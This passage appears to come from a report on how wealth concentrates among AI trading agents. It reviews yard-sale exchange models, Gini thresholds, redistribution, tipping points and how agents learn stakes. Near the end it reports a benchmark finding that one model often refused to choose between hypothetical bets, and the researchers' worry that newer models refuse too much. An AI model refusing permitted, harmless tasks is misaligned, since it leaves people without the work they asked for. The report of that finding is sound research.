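The yard-sale rule is only one way to make trade fair. *Wealth concentration in systems with unbiased binary exchanges* (Cardoso, Gonçalves and Iglesias, 2020) proves that the Gini cannot fall under any pairwise trading rule that conserves wealth and leaves both partners' expected balances unchanged.

One example is a fair version of Ispolatov's rule, in which the loser pays a fraction of its own balance. If that fraction is a tenth, a trade between agents with 12 and 4 credits is fair if the richer one wins three times out of four, since it has a 3/4 chance of gaining 0.4 credits and a 1/4 chance of losing 1.2. Wealth also condenses under this version.

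Two years later, Cardoso, Goncalves and Iglesias (2022), in *Equal opportunities lead to maximum wealth inequality*, dropped the requirement that agents trade in pairs. Total wealth can grow, and agents can trade in groups or invest separately without ever meeting. They can also differ in how much they risk. The main requirement is that every agent expects the same percentage return in each period:

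$$E[x_{i,t+1}] = \alpha_t\,x_{i,t}$$

xᵢ,ₜ is agent i's wealth at time t, and αₜ is the same for every agent. Agents must also live forever, never go into debt, and face some risk whenever they have money.

The proof again relies on absolute values. The expected absolute gap between two agents' balances cannot shrink relative to the mean. It must grow if the balances are equal, because the gap starts at zero and risk makes the balances differ. In an infinitely large population, the Gini therefore rises in every period until a vanishing share of agents has all the wealth.

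If an operator gave a thousand identical AI agents the same budget to invest in outside markets, and their luck was independent, their balances would grow unequal in the same way, even if the agents never traded with each other.

### When the Gini stops short of one

Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the Gini tends to 1 in every market that meets their conditions. This is slightly too strong, because the Gini can keep rising forever and still level off below 1. Suppose agents start equal, trade once per round, stake 10% in the first round and halve their stake each round after. They always face some risk, but no balance ever moves more than 22% from its starting value, and the Gini never gets much above 0.1. For the Gini to tend to 1, the risk must not fade too quickly, but it could do so if agents can choose their own stakes.

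The Gini can also stop short of one if agents can only trade with certain partners. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel (2012), in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks*, simulated yard-sale trade on several kinds of network and found that a nonzero share of the agents kept some wealth. According to *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025), Börgers and Greengard have since proved that on a broad class of networks wealth condenses only locally, so no two rich agents are neighbours. A rich agent whose neighbours are all broke has nobody left to trade with, so it faces no risk and the theorem about equal returns doesn't apply to it.

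The payments that Ling and colleagues mapped on x402 form stars, and this shape can matter a lot. If one hub and 99 customers start with equal balances and the customers trade only with the hub, then in the limit the hub has either everything or nothing. Fair trades don't change the hub's expected balance, so it has only a 1% chance of ending up with everything. The other 99% of the time, the hub goes broke and the customers keep the balances they have at that point. Real hubs usually charge for their services, so they probably don't trade at fair odds.

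Even if the Gini coefficient levels off on a network, it may later rise again. *Scaling in local to global condensation of wealth on sparse networks* (Lee and Lee, 2023) studies a model that adds transfers in proportion to the sender's wealth. Inequality stopped growing for a while once the rich agents had taken all their neighbours' wealth. It then started growing again because the transfers, which are a form of redistribution, let separate fortunes move through the network and merge.

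### How fast can fair trade raise the Gini?

An upper limit on how fast fair trades can raise the Gini coefficient would be useful to an operator, because a faster rise would be evidence of another cause. Cohen and Boghosian knew of no explicit limit for any model of this kind, and derived one for a modified yard-sale model.

In their version the usual rule applies as long as the poorer partner has less than the mean balance. Above the mean, the stake grows only with the square root of the poorer partner's balance. If the poorer partner has four times the mean, for example, it stakes what an agent with twice the mean would stake under the usual rule. The Gini then satisfies

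$$\frac{dG}{dt} \le \gamma\,P_{\max}\,(1-G)$$

where P_max is the highest point of the wealth density. The factor 1 − G means that the limit tightens as the poor have less left to lose. If P_max stays below some ceiling, the distance between the Gini and 1 can shrink no faster than exponentially.

The proof works only if the square of the stake, apart from the constant γ, is no larger than the poorer partner's balance. The ordinary yard-sale rule violates this condition whenever both partners have more than the mean balance, so the proof uses the modified rule. Cohen and Boghosian extend the result to other rules that meet the condition.

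Cohen and Boghosian also checked the limit numerically, using 1,000 simulated particles to represent the population. The limit held but became looser over time. As wealth concentrates, more agents crowd near zero, which raises P_max and makes the limit less informative when an operator would most want it. Cohen and Boghosian don't know whether a similar limit holds for a finite number of agents. To apply their limit to real balances, an operator would also have to estimate P_max, and the estimate would depend on the amount of smoothing used to turn the balances into a curve.

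### What should an operator make of a rising Gini?

When honest, equally skilled agents trade on fair terms, the operator should expect the Gini coefficient to rise steadily, so the rise alone is not a sign of misconduct. One agent getting far ahead is not suspicious either, because one agent always does so by luck in the yard-sale model.

If every pair in a yard-sale market keeps meeting, the Gini will eventually pass any fixed threshold below its maximum of 1 − 1/N. It would cross Lei and Lei's threshold of 0.7 in every such market with more than three agents, and when it did would depend mostly on the size of the stakes and how often the agents traded. The baseline therefore has to change with the number of trades so far. Cheating can also raise the Gini, so a rise doesn't rule it out.

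In a large market of this kind, fair trades cannot, on average, produce a lasting fall in the Gini coefficient, so such a fall would be more surprising than a rise. It would suggest that owners were topping up poor accounts, that richer agents were systematically losing to poorer ones, or that a rich agent had split its money between several accounts.

A rise in the Gini coefficient can end in monopoly for one agent and exclusion for nearly all the others, even if nobody caused it on purpose. The damage can begin well before that point. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* warns that wealthy agents may use their money to secure privileged positions instead of performing better.

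The market also loses its liquidity, which Cardoso and colleagues define as the fraction of total wealth that changes hands per unit of time. They proved that liquidity falls to zero as the Gini approaches 1, provided that agents stop trading only when they are broke, and they call this the "thermal death of the market".

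## What stops wealth from concentrating, and would a Gini threshold show the tipping point?

A market can avoid condensation if its trades favour the poorer partner enough, or if something keeps moving wealth from rich agents to poor ones. Either way, there is a tipping point beyond which one agent ends up with a large part or all of the wealth. No single Gini value marks that point. In the models below, a market close to its tipping point can have a Gini of about 0.16, while a stable one can have a Gini of 0.87.

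### How much must the odds favour the poorer partner?

Suppose that the poorer partner in a yard-sale trade wins with probability p instead of one half. *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* finds the tipping point by following a very poor agent, which is the poorer partner in practically all its trades. Each trade multiplies its wealth by 1 + f or 1 − f, where f is the stake. Its long-run fate depends on the average logarithm of that multiplier:

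$$p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

If this is positive, agents that become poor tend to recover, and the market settles down. If it is negative, they keep shrinking and wealth condenses. Setting it to zero gives the critical probability:

$$p^* = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-f}}{\ln\frac{1+f}{1-f}}$$

With a stake of 10%, this is 0.1054 divided by 0.2007, or about 0.525. The poorer partner has to win 52.5% of the time.

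| Stake (f) | Critical probability (p*) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.503 |
| 10% | 0.525 |
| 25% | 0.563 |
| 50% | 0.631 |
| 90% | 0.782 |

When stakes are small, the poorer partner needs an edge of about a quarter of the stake. *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions* (Moukarzel, 2011) shows that the same test works for any mix of gains and losses. The test explains why wealth condensed in Boghosian's casino example although the poorer partner profited on average. Wealth also condenses at a stake of 10% and odds of 52%, where the poorer partner gains an average of 0.4% of its wealth per trade.

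An operator would struggle to tell which side of the tipping point a market was on. With a 52% chance of winning each trade, a very poor agent typically loses about 0.1% of its wealth per trade, and with a 53% chance it typically gains about 0.1%. But each trade moves its wealth up or down by 10%, so the agent would have to trade about 10,000 times before the trend was as large as the random variation.

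If agents stake different fractions of their wealth, the critical probability differs between agents. When the poorer partner has a 60% chance of winning each trade, an agent that stakes less than about 39% recovers from poverty, while one that stakes more keeps getting poorer. Such a market could permanently exclude the agents that stake the largest fractions without ever producing a monopoly.

### How much redistribution does it take?

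The other remedy leaves the odds even but takes a small levy from every agent in proportion to its wealth and shares the proceeds equally. Agents with more than the mean balance pay more than they get back, and agents with less receive more than they pay. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, add this levy to the yard-sale model. An agent with wealth w that trades with a partner with wealth x then has an expected or actual change of

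$$\Delta w = \eta f\min(w,x) + \tau f^2(\mu - w)$$

where η is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and μ is the mean balance. The levy per trade is τf². It scales with the square of the stake because that is how fast luck spreads the balances out, so τ measures the strength of redistribution relative to luck.

Any positive levy prevents complete condensation. The Gini settles at a level that depends only on τ, as long as individual trades are small, and Boghosian and colleagues fitted a formula to their numerical solutions:

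$$G \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2.3682\,\tau^{0.5943}}$$

| Levy per trade, at a stake of 10% | τ | Stable Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.30 |

A levy of a tenth of a percent is therefore enough to turn a market heading for monopoly into one with a Gini of 0.62. Doubling the agents' stakes without changing the levy would raise the Gini to 0.79. Lowering the Gini from 0.5 to 0.25 takes about 6.4 times as much redistribution, and lowering it further to 0.1 means multiplying redistribution by about 6.4 again.

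With redistribution, the Gini can also fall. The theorem that fair trade never lowers the expected Gini no longer applies, and a market's Gini will fall to its stable level if it starts above it.

New money can keep wealth from concentrating, as a levy can, if it is spread evenly enough. In *Simulation of a generalized asset exchange model with economic growth* (Liu, Lubbers and colleagues, 2021), total wealth grows by a fixed percentage after each round of trades, and each agent receives a share of the growth in proportion to its wealth raised to the power λ. At λ = 0 every agent gets the same amount, and the market is stable. The tipping point is λ = 1, where each agent's share of the growth matches its share of the wealth, so growth changes nobody's relative position and wealth condenses as if there were no growth.

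### What happens when the rich have an advantage?

Rich agents might get better odds because they are rich, for instance by paying for better information or faster computers. This is wealth-attained advantage, and it works against redistribution. In the extended yard-sale model of Boghosian and colleagues, the richer partner's edge grows with the gap between the two balances. If an agent with wealth w trades with one with wealth x, the average of η is no longer zero but

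$$E[\eta] = \zeta f\,\frac{w-x}{\mu}$$

where ζ is the strength of the advantage. Equal partners still have even odds. If ζ is 0.2, the stake is 10% and the gap is five times the mean balance, the richer partner wins 55% of the time. (The formula is meant for small stakes, since otherwise a very large gap would push the probability above one.)

The market tips when ζ exceeds τ. To see why, imagine one agent so rich that its partners' balances are negligible next to its own. Suppose it holds a share c of all wealth. Its partners have (1 − c)μ on average, so its advantage earns it about ζf²(1 − c) of its wealth per trade, while the levy costs it τf². The gain beats the cost as long as ζ(1 − c) is greater than τ, so the rich agent keeps growing until

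$$c = 1 - \frac{\tau}{\zeta}$$

If ζ is less than τ, no agent can sustain such a position. If ζ is 25% greater than τ, one agent ends up with a fifth of all wealth, and if ζ is twice τ, it ends up with half. The other agents share the rest in a stable distribution, so the oligarchy is only partial. Simulations with 64 to 512 agents matched this formula more closely as the number of agents increased.

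The Gini has no jump at the transition. It has a kink, where it starts to climb faster as the advantage increases. Beyond that point, it combines the oligarch's share with the inequality among the others:

$$G = 1 - (1-c)(1-G_{\text{rest}})$$

If an oligarch holds a fifth of the wealth and the Gini among everyone else is 0.3, the overall Gini is 0.44. That is lower than the 0.5 that identical agents reach by pooling and randomly splitting their money. Keeping everyone else that equal would take heavy redistribution, but the model allows it.

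### Debt and the American wealth data

This model has been checked against real data once, though the data describe households rather than software. In 2016, about 10.9% of the US population owed more than they owned, but the extended model does not allow negative wealth. *The Affine Wealth Model* (Li, Boghosian and Li, 2016) lets an agent lose more than it has by adding a fixed amount to both partners' wealth before each trade and subtracting it afterwards.

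Li and colleagues fitted the resulting Lorenz curves to ten US surveys of household finances from 1989 to 2016, supplemented with the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. With three adjustable parameters, for redistribution, advantage and debt, the average error was under 0.16%. In every survey year, the best fit was past the transition, with between 22% and 32% of wealth held by a vanishingly small group.

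The Gini was a poor guide to the oligarchy's share. Between 2007 and 2010 the Gini rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but the oligarchy's estimated share fell from 32% to 22%. Removing the advantage entirely, while keeping the redistribution and debt parameters fitted to the 2016 survey, would eliminate the oligarchy's 30% share. Yet the Gini would drop only from 0.86 to about 0.80, according to the redistribution formula above.

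However, the oligarchy is a feature of the fitted curve, not an identified group of people. Its estimated share of wealth depends heavily on the model. When Li and colleagues fitted the 2013 data without allowing for debt, the share was 8% instead of about 30%. They also assumed that the economy was close to its stable distribution in each survey year. An operator with a complete ledger could read the largest balance directly instead of inferring the share.

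### Would a fixed threshold reveal the tipping point?

In some models, the Gini does get very high near the tipping point. If the poorer partner's odds don't depend on the size of the wealth gap, the market tips straight into complete oligarchy. As those odds fall towards the critical probability, poor agents recover more slowly, their balances spread over more orders of magnitude, and the stable Gini approaches 1.

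*The unfair consequences of equal opportunities*, by Caon, Gonçalves and Iglesias, reports a similar result in simulations of 1,000 agents. The simulations tilt the odds towards the poorer partner by an amount that grows with the relative wealth gap. Without any tilt the Gini goes to 1, and it settles at lower values as the tilt increases. In markets like these, an operator could at least treat a stable Gini near 1 as a sign that the market is close to the tipping point.

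Even there, a market can have a steady Gini before it has settled. Caon and colleagues found that the Gini levelled off quickly while the correlation between agents' earlier and later balances kept changing. When the loser had to pay a fraction of its own wealth, the correlation kept rising in most runs because, on average, rich agents were still getting richer and poor agents poorer.

When advantage depends on the size of the wealth gap, as in the extended yard-sale model, the Gini at the transition is high if redistribution and advantage are both weak, and low if both are strong. Boghosian and colleagues offer a rough rule for national economies: a wealth Gini above 0.6 probably means that an economy is past the transition, unless redistribution is very low, and one below 0.3 probably means that it has not reached the transition, unless redistribution is very high. They concede that the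 redistribution parameter is hard to relate to real data. This rule could easily mislead an operator, since a market with 10% stakes, a levy of 0.1% per trade and no advantage for the rich has a Gini of 0.62 but is not past the transition.

The growth model of Liu and colleagues shows the opposite error, a low Gini close to the tipping point. With stakes of 1% and growth of 10% per round, they set λ to 0.99, just short of the tipping point at 1. The richest of 1,000 agents had only about twice the mean balance. The average squared deviation from the mean was 0.084, which implies a Gini of about 0.16 if the balances follow a roughly bell-shaped curve. Doubling the stakes would roughly quadruple the squared deviation and so raise the Gini, without bringing λ any closer to 1.

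Liu and colleagues considered using the Gini to characterise the transition but rejected it. Physicists often recognise an approaching transition by growing fluctuations in some quantity, but in a very large population with a stable distribution, the Gini does not fluctuate. They instead used the share of wealth held by everyone except the richest agent. In the limit of a large population, this share is 1 on one side of the transition and 0 on the other, so it shows which side an economy is on but not whether it is approaching the transition.

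Changes in rank were more informative. Below the transition, the correlation between agents' earlier and later wealth ranks eventually fell to zero, so every agent had a chance to rise, but at λ = 1 and above it never reached zero. However, turnover also slows near the transition. The time one agent stayed the richest grew roughly in inverse proportion to the distance from the tipping point, so an operator close to that point would have to wait longest to learn which side of it the economy was on.

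### Why can a market past the transition still have a low Gini?

All the values so far describe markets that have had time to settle. A market that starts with equal balances has a Gini of 0 whatever its rules, and an oligarch needs time to grow. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, show that its share of the wealth follows a logistic equation, the same one that describes a population growing towards the limit of its food supply:

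$$\frac{dc}{dt} = c\,\big[\zeta(1-c) - \tau\big]$$

Here one trade per agent advances t by f². While c is small, the share grows exponentially at rate ζ − τ, so growth starts more slowly when the market is closer to the transition.

If the richest agent in a market of 1,000 agents with 10% stakes, τ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.2 has twice the mean balance, it holds 0.2% of the wealth. Its share will eventually reach 50%, but at first it doubles only about every 700 trades per agent. It reaches 2% after about 2,300 trades per agent. Until then it adds at most 0.02 to the Gini of the other 999 agents, so almost all of the Gini the operator sees comes from them. The share then takes another 3,200 trades per agent to reach 25%.

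The equation describes an infinitely large population, so these times are only a guide for a market of 1,000. It also has to start with an oligarch who already holds some wealth, because a share of zero stays at zero. In a real market, an agent would have to gain that initial lead by luck, which could happen early or late.

Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they suddenly raised λ from 0.8 in a stable market, pushing it across the transition. The richest agent's wealth grew exponentially at first, doubling about every 270 rounds at λ = 1.01 and every 160 rounds at λ = 1.05.

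A late alarm could be harmful because the damage can remain after its cause is removed. In the growth model, once one agent holds all the wealth, lowering λ to just below 1 does not help the others, because agents with nothing still receive no share of the growth. Wagner also finds that when richer agents gain extra advantages, the starting distribution can determine how the market develops, so two markets with identical rules could need different baselines.

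### Who counts as part of the population?

A market can also look stable because its losers have left. Bartolucci and Bauermann (2026), in *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource*, study a market with no luck and no redistribution. When two agents meet, the richer one takes

$$\eta\,(x_i^{\alpha} - x_j^{\alpha})$$

from the poorer one, or everything the poorer one has if that is less. Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the richer and poorer agents' holdings, η is now a constant that sets the size of the transfers, and α sets how steeply the advantage rises with wealth. An agent that reaches zero is out for good.

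At any moment, agents above a critical size grow and agents below it shrink. The critical size keeps rising as agents drop out, so an agent can grow steadily for a long time and then start to shrink once the critical size exceeds its own. The simulations started with differences of about 1% between agents and ended with nearly all of them broke.

The Gini of the whole population is

$$G = p_0 + (1-p_0)\,G_{\text{active}}$$

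where p₀ is the fraction of agents that are broke and G_active is the Gini of the rest. After an initial period, when α is 1 or less, G_active stops changing, provided that the starting distribution did not have too heavy an upper tail. At α = 1 it is exactly 0.5, and at α = 1/2 their formula gives about 0.32. The overall Gini meanwhile goes to 1, exponentially when α = 1 and as a power law when α is smaller. When α is above 1, their equations predict that a vanishing fraction of agents takes everything within a finite time.

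This makes the Gini misleading for any operator that deletes empty accounts. At α = 1, the surviving agents' balances follow the same exponential distribution, with the same Gini of 0.5, as in a harmless market where agents pool their money and split it at random. The operator would see a normal Gini while the number of agents fell towards one. If it kept the empty accounts in the calculation, the Gini would be 0.75 when half the agents were broke and 0.95 when 90% were.

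Bartolucci and Bauermann suggest that their equations could also describe competition through auctions or platforms, where an agent's success depends on a market-wide threshold rather than on meetings between pairs of agents. They add that the model cannot identify the source of an advantage or a way to reduce it.

### Can inequality indices warn of a critical point?

Physicists have used the Gini as an early warning in quite different systems, together with the Kolkata index, k, which is defined so that the richest fraction 1 − k of a population holds a fraction k of the total. If the richest 20% of people hold 80% of the wealth, k is 0.8. With perfect equality, k is 0.5 and the Gini is 0, but the Gini rises faster as inequality grows and can reach the same value as k.

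*Success of Social Inequality Measures in Predicting Critical or Failure Points* (Ghosh, Biswas and Chakrabarti, 2022) reviews systems in which the two indices meet at about 0.86 shortly before a critical point. In one, a computer fills the squares of a grid at random until a connected cluster spans it, which happens when about 59.3% of the squares are full. The indices of the cluster sizes meet when 56.5% are full. In a standard sandpile model, the indices of the avalanche sizes meet at an average height of 2.087, just below the critical height of 2.125. But in bundles of fibres under increasing load, the Gini is only about 0.45 and k about 0.65 when the bundle breaks.

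*Critical scaling through Gini index* (2022) gives a mathematical reason for the crossing. Some responses, such as a magnet's sensitivity to an external field, become infinite at the critical point. If such a response grows steeply enough, the Gini and Kolkata indices of its recorded values must meet before that point, usually very close to it. *Universal critical phase diagram using Gini index* (2024) extends the method to systems with several parameters. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Social Inequality and Coincidence of Gini and Kolkata indices* (2021) links the crossing to unrestricted competition in society as well.

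An alarm set at a Gini of 0.86 does not work for balances in a trading market. Ghosh and colleagues single out the simple exchange model, with its Gini of 0.5 and k of 0.68, as the one system in their review without a critical point. The yard-sale model has a critical point, so it is a fairer test. Moukarzel finds that while wealth is condensing, balances fall off exponentially with rank. For such balances, the Gini and k meet at 1 − e⁻², or 0.865, which is very close to the physicists' value. By then, however, the richest agent has about 2.6 million times as much as the poorest. The market has been condensing since its first trade, so the crossing comes too late to serve as a warning.

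When wealth is redistributed, the Gini no longer shows whether an oligarch can form. In a market where the rich have no advantage and no oligarch can form, the Gini still settles at 0.87 with a levy of 0.01% per trade and stakes of 10%. With strong redistribution and a slightly stronger advantage for the rich, an oligarch can take a fifth of the wealth while the Gini stays near 0.44.

The physical method instead measures the inequality of cluster sizes, avalanches or responses as a system approaches its critical point. The closest equivalent for a market would be the fluctuations of individual balances, whose variance in the growth model rises roughly as 1/(1 − λ). An operator would have to record those fluctuations while the advantage of the rich gradually increased, because a single snapshot of the balances does not show them.

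## What changes when agents learn how much to risk?

Most exchange models fix each agent's stake before trading begins. A real agent might stake more or less after losing money, and its habits could change suddenly if its developer switched to a new language model. If trades are fair, learning how much to stake cannot make the expected Gini coefficient fall, but it can change how fast the Gini rises and where it stops. If trades favour the poorer partner, learning can raise or lower the Gini.

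### Markets with fixed stakes

Iglesias, Gonçalves and colleagues (2003), in *Correlation between Risk Aversion and Wealth distribution*, give each agent a risk aversion β that stays constant throughout a run. The agent stakes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth in every trade, so an agent with β = 0 stakes everything and one with β = 1 never plays. The loser pays the smaller of the two stakes:

$$\Delta w = \min\big[(1-\beta_i)\,w_i,\;(1-\beta_j)\,w_j\big]$$

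If every agent has the same β, this is the ordinary yard-sale rule.

In one set of simulations, 100,000 agents shared the same β, and the poorer partner had a fixed probability of winning. When agents were cautious and the odds strongly favoured the poor, nearly everyone ended up with similar wealth. With bolder agents and odds closer to even, the wealth distribution became skewed, then exponential, and at the extreme one or a few agents held everything.

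In another set, each agent drew its β at random between 0 and 1, and the poorer partner's chance of winning grew with the wealth gap:

$$p = \frac12 + b\,\frac{w_{\text{rich}} - w_{\text{poor}}}{w_{\text{rich}} + w_{\text{poor}}}$$

Here b sets how strongly the odds favor the poorer agent, from 0 (even odds) to 0.5. If b is 0.1, an agent wins 55% of its trades against a partner three times as rich, and almost 60% against a vastly richer one. Wealth still condensed at even odds, though slowly. It didn't condense at b = 0.5, but balances ranged over as much as five orders of magnitude. Cautious agents were richer on average, but the very richest and very poorest agents were bold.

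Iglesias and colleagues pointed out that real people change how much they risk in response to their results, and left this for later work.

### What is there to learn in a fair market?

Economists call an agent risk-averse if it prefers 10 credits for certain to a coin toss between 0 and 20. If only money is at stake, such an agent should refuse every fair trade, however small. An agent with a β of 0.9 accepts every fair trade but keeps it small, and this difference matters once agents can choose their own stakes.

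At even odds, an agent that cares only about its average balance has nothing to learn about how much to stake, because no stake changes that average. This is true even if the agent bases its stakes on past results, such as by doubling after every loss, as long as it chooses each stake before the coin lands. The proof that the expected Gini cannot fall relies on the same property, so it also applies to agents that learn. It would no longer apply if agents learned to get better odds, because their trades would no longer be fair.

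Agents might instead copy whoever is richest. Greenberg and Gao describe models in which agents play cooperation games with their neighbours and tend to adopt the strategy of the richest one. In a fair market, this would probably make high stakes more common. Agents that stake more have more variable balances, so they are overrepresented among both the richest and the poorest, but other agents copy only the richest.

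The richest agents can be misleading examples of how much to risk. Julian Neñer and Fabiana Laguna simulated 10,000 separate markets and recorded the stake of the richest agent in each after 50,000 rounds of trading at even odds. *Optimal risk in a wealth exchange model* (2021) concludes that an agent's chance of ending up with everything increases with its risk. This conflicts with Börgers and Greengard's proof that the chance equals the agent's initial share of the wealth, however cautious it is, probably because many of the simulated markets had not finished condensing. A bold agent is more likely to be in the lead at a given moment, but no more likely to be the last one with money. Agents that copied the leader would make the Gini rise faster without raising their own expected wealth.

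### When agents learn to stop trading

Agents that are risk-averse in the economist's sense would instead learn to stake less. If they all learn to stake nothing, trade stops and the Gini coefficient stays where it is.

Suppose a large population starts with equal balances, each agent makes ten trades at a stake of 10%, and then everyone stops trading. The Gini coefficient stays at about 0.16. This value reflects how quickly the agents stopped taking risks, not whether the market was fair.

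Whether a fair market freezes or condenses depends on the sum of the squared stakes. If an agent's stake is 10% divided by the number of trades it has made, the squares have a finite sum and the market freezes. If the stake is 10% divided by the square root of that number, the sum grows without limit. Wealth then condenses if every pair keeps meeting, but this takes an enormous number of trades.

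Börgers and Greengard's proof that large trades must eventually stop in a fair market still works if agents learn, as long as they choose their stakes before the coin toss. When stakes are fixed, large trades can stop only because all agents but one are nearly broke, but when agents learn, large trades can also stop because agents no longer take part.

An operator who sees trade dwindling could use the Gini to tell these cases apart, since it would be near its maximum in the first and could have any value in the second. The Gini alone would not reveal a freeze. A market frozen at 0.16 looks more equal than almost any working market, but it no longer allocates anything to the people its agents represent.

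### Which stakes do best when the odds favour the poor?

When the poorer partner has an advantage, an agent's stake affects its long-run wealth, so it can benefit from learning how much to risk. *Optimal risk in wealth exchange models* (2020) reports a critical level of risk above which agents always eventually lose everything.

Laguna gives the critical stake as 64% when b is 0.2, from simulations of 10,000 agents with fixed stakes drawn evenly between 0 and 100%. The logarithm test for a very poor agent gives about 72%. The difference may arise because the simulation removes any agent whose balance drops below a tiny minimum. An agent with a stake just under the theoretical limit recovers so slowly that a run of bad luck can eliminate it before it recovers.

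With a critical stake of 64%, about 36% of these agents go broke, which alone puts the Gini at 0.36 or more. Bold agents collect most of the wealth early on but later lose it to more cautious ones, and the Gini peaks before it settles. An operator who judged strategies by their early results would therefore pick ones that end in ruin.

Excessive caution has a cost too. Laguna finds that agents with very low stakes always keep a fair amount of wealth but never become rich. At b = 0.1, Giordano, Cortés and colleagues (2025), in *Limiting risk to reduce inequality*, found that agents staking about 27% accumulated the most. They call this the Kelly risk, after a rule for making a gambler's money grow as fast as possible in the long run. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, the Kelly stake is

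$$f^* = 2p - 1$$

This is only 20% when p is 0.6. But the market differs slightly from the gambler's problem, because an agent's odds worsen as it catches up with its partners and because the partner's stake sometimes determines the payment.

Giordano and colleagues also tested limits on how much an agent can stake. At even odds, a lower limit only delayed condensation. This agrees with *Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (2025), which reports that one agent eventually takes everything whatever the distribution of stakes. When the poor had an advantage, a lower limit reduced the final Gini. So if all the agents in a market learned to be more cautious, the Gini might fall permanently or only rise more slowly, depending on the odds.

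### Evolved strategies

Neñer and Laguna later let some agents find their own stakes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful strategies and varies them at random. According to Greenberg and Gao, the evolved values approached the optimum from the earlier work.

Neñer and Laguna (2021), in *Finding optimal strategies in the Yard-Sale model using neuroevolution techniques*, report that adding trained agents increased inequality, even though trained agents avoid the stakes that lead to ruin. A plausible reason is that the trained agents did well at the expense of the untrained ones.

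We can't infer from this what would happen if every agent learned, because the best stake depends on what the other agents do. The 27% optimum comes from markets with a wide range of stakes. When Giordano and colleagues capped stakes at a low level, the agents with the highest stakes did best.

### Stakes that depend on the odds

*Living in an Irrational Society*, by Fuentes, Kuperman and Iglesias, assumes that agents already know their chance of winning each trade and don't have to learn it. In the case the paper calls rational, both partners stake more when their odds are better. The poorer partner stakes 2p − 1, which is the Kelly fraction, although the paper doesn't describe it that way. Fuentes and colleagues then raise one side's stakes until it risks everything it has in every trade, and do the same with "irrational" agents, which stake more when their odds are worse.

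| Poorer partner's stake | Richer partner's stake | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| More when its odds are better | More when its odds are better | 0.17 |
| Everything, always | More when its odds are better | 0.85 |
| More when its odds are worse | More when its odds are worse | 0.37 |
| More when its odds are worse | Everything, always | Close to 1 |

The 100,000 agents started with balances spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, which gives a Gini of 1/3, so the rational rule roughly halved the Gini, partly by discouraging trade. Two agents with similar balances have nearly even odds, so the poorer one stakes almost nothing. In a fair market, where p is always 0.5, the poorer agent would always stake nothing and trade would stop at once.

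The market rules, including the advantage for the poor, are the same in all four rows. An operator who knew those rules perfectly, but not how agents chose their stakes, could not predict whether the Gini would be 0.17 or 0.85.

### An economy of neural networks

*An Economy of Neural Networks* (Kuriksha, 2021) studies agents that learn from experience how much to save, rather than how much to gamble. Each agent earns a fluctuating income, receives interest on its savings and cannot borrow. A small neural network sets how much it saves each year. Several times a year, the agent reviews a sample of past and hypothetical situations and adjusts the network towards choices that would have made it better off. The agents don't trade in pairs, so this is not an exchange model.

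| Type of agent | Gini of wealth | Agents with almost no savings |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 0.411 | 2.6% |
| Neural network, more learning | 0.486 | 7.2% |
| Neural network, less learning | 0.535 | 15.7% |

The weaker learners had smaller networks, shorter memories and a quarter as many learning steps per year.

Much of the extra inequality comes from two learning traps. Some agents learn to spend more than they have. The borrowing limit overrides this choice, so small changes to the agent's network don't change the outcome. The agent gets no signal about which way to adjust and stays at zero savings. Other agents save far too much and become so rich that mistakes barely affect their wellbeing, so they adjust very little. Kuriksha finds that the weaker learners would need 13.6% more consumption to be as well off as rational agents.

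All the networks start with nearly the same rule, which is to keep savings unchanged. They diverge because they have different incomes, start with different wealth and learn from different random samples. Copies of the same program can therefore develop different strategies. If an operator's Gini baseline assumed rational savers, it would be about 0.12 too low for the weaker learners, even without misconduct. The operator could also miss the save-nothing trap, which is a form of exclusion, because a Gini of 0.535 is unremarkable in most exchange models.

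### How much do language models risk?

Researchers have measured the risk attitudes of language models mostly by offering them hypothetical bets. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount. A model's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure thing. This was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral in this test. Smaller models changed less regularly. The smallest became more risk-averse between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, with its certainty equivalent falling from 8.97 to 7.06, but it also ended up close to neutral.

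The trend is not universal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models, and its certainty equivalent shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the offers together or one at a time. Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that the newest models are becoming either stubbornly risk-neutral or so cautious that they refuse too much. In a market of fair trades, risk-neutral agents would have no objection to large stakes, which push the Gini up quickly, while agents that refused to bet would leave it unchanged.

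Other studies differ on how risk attitudes have changed and how stable they are. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) finds that models gambled more from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, but attributes this partly to weaker loss aversion and finds no significant change in risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse to varying degrees in an investment task, though their preferences changed with the prompt. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models keep the same relative attitude across very different tasks. The last two findings are compatible because a model could remain less risk-averse than others even if a new prompt made all of them more cautious.

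Prompts can change how much risk a model takes. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), base versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 scored in the mid-to-high 20s on a scale of risk-seeking when asked directly. Cautious prompts brought their scores down to the low 20s, and aggressive prompts raised them to between 30 and 45. Two agents on the same model could therefore stake quite different amounts because their owners wrote different instructions.

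### Stakes after wins and losses

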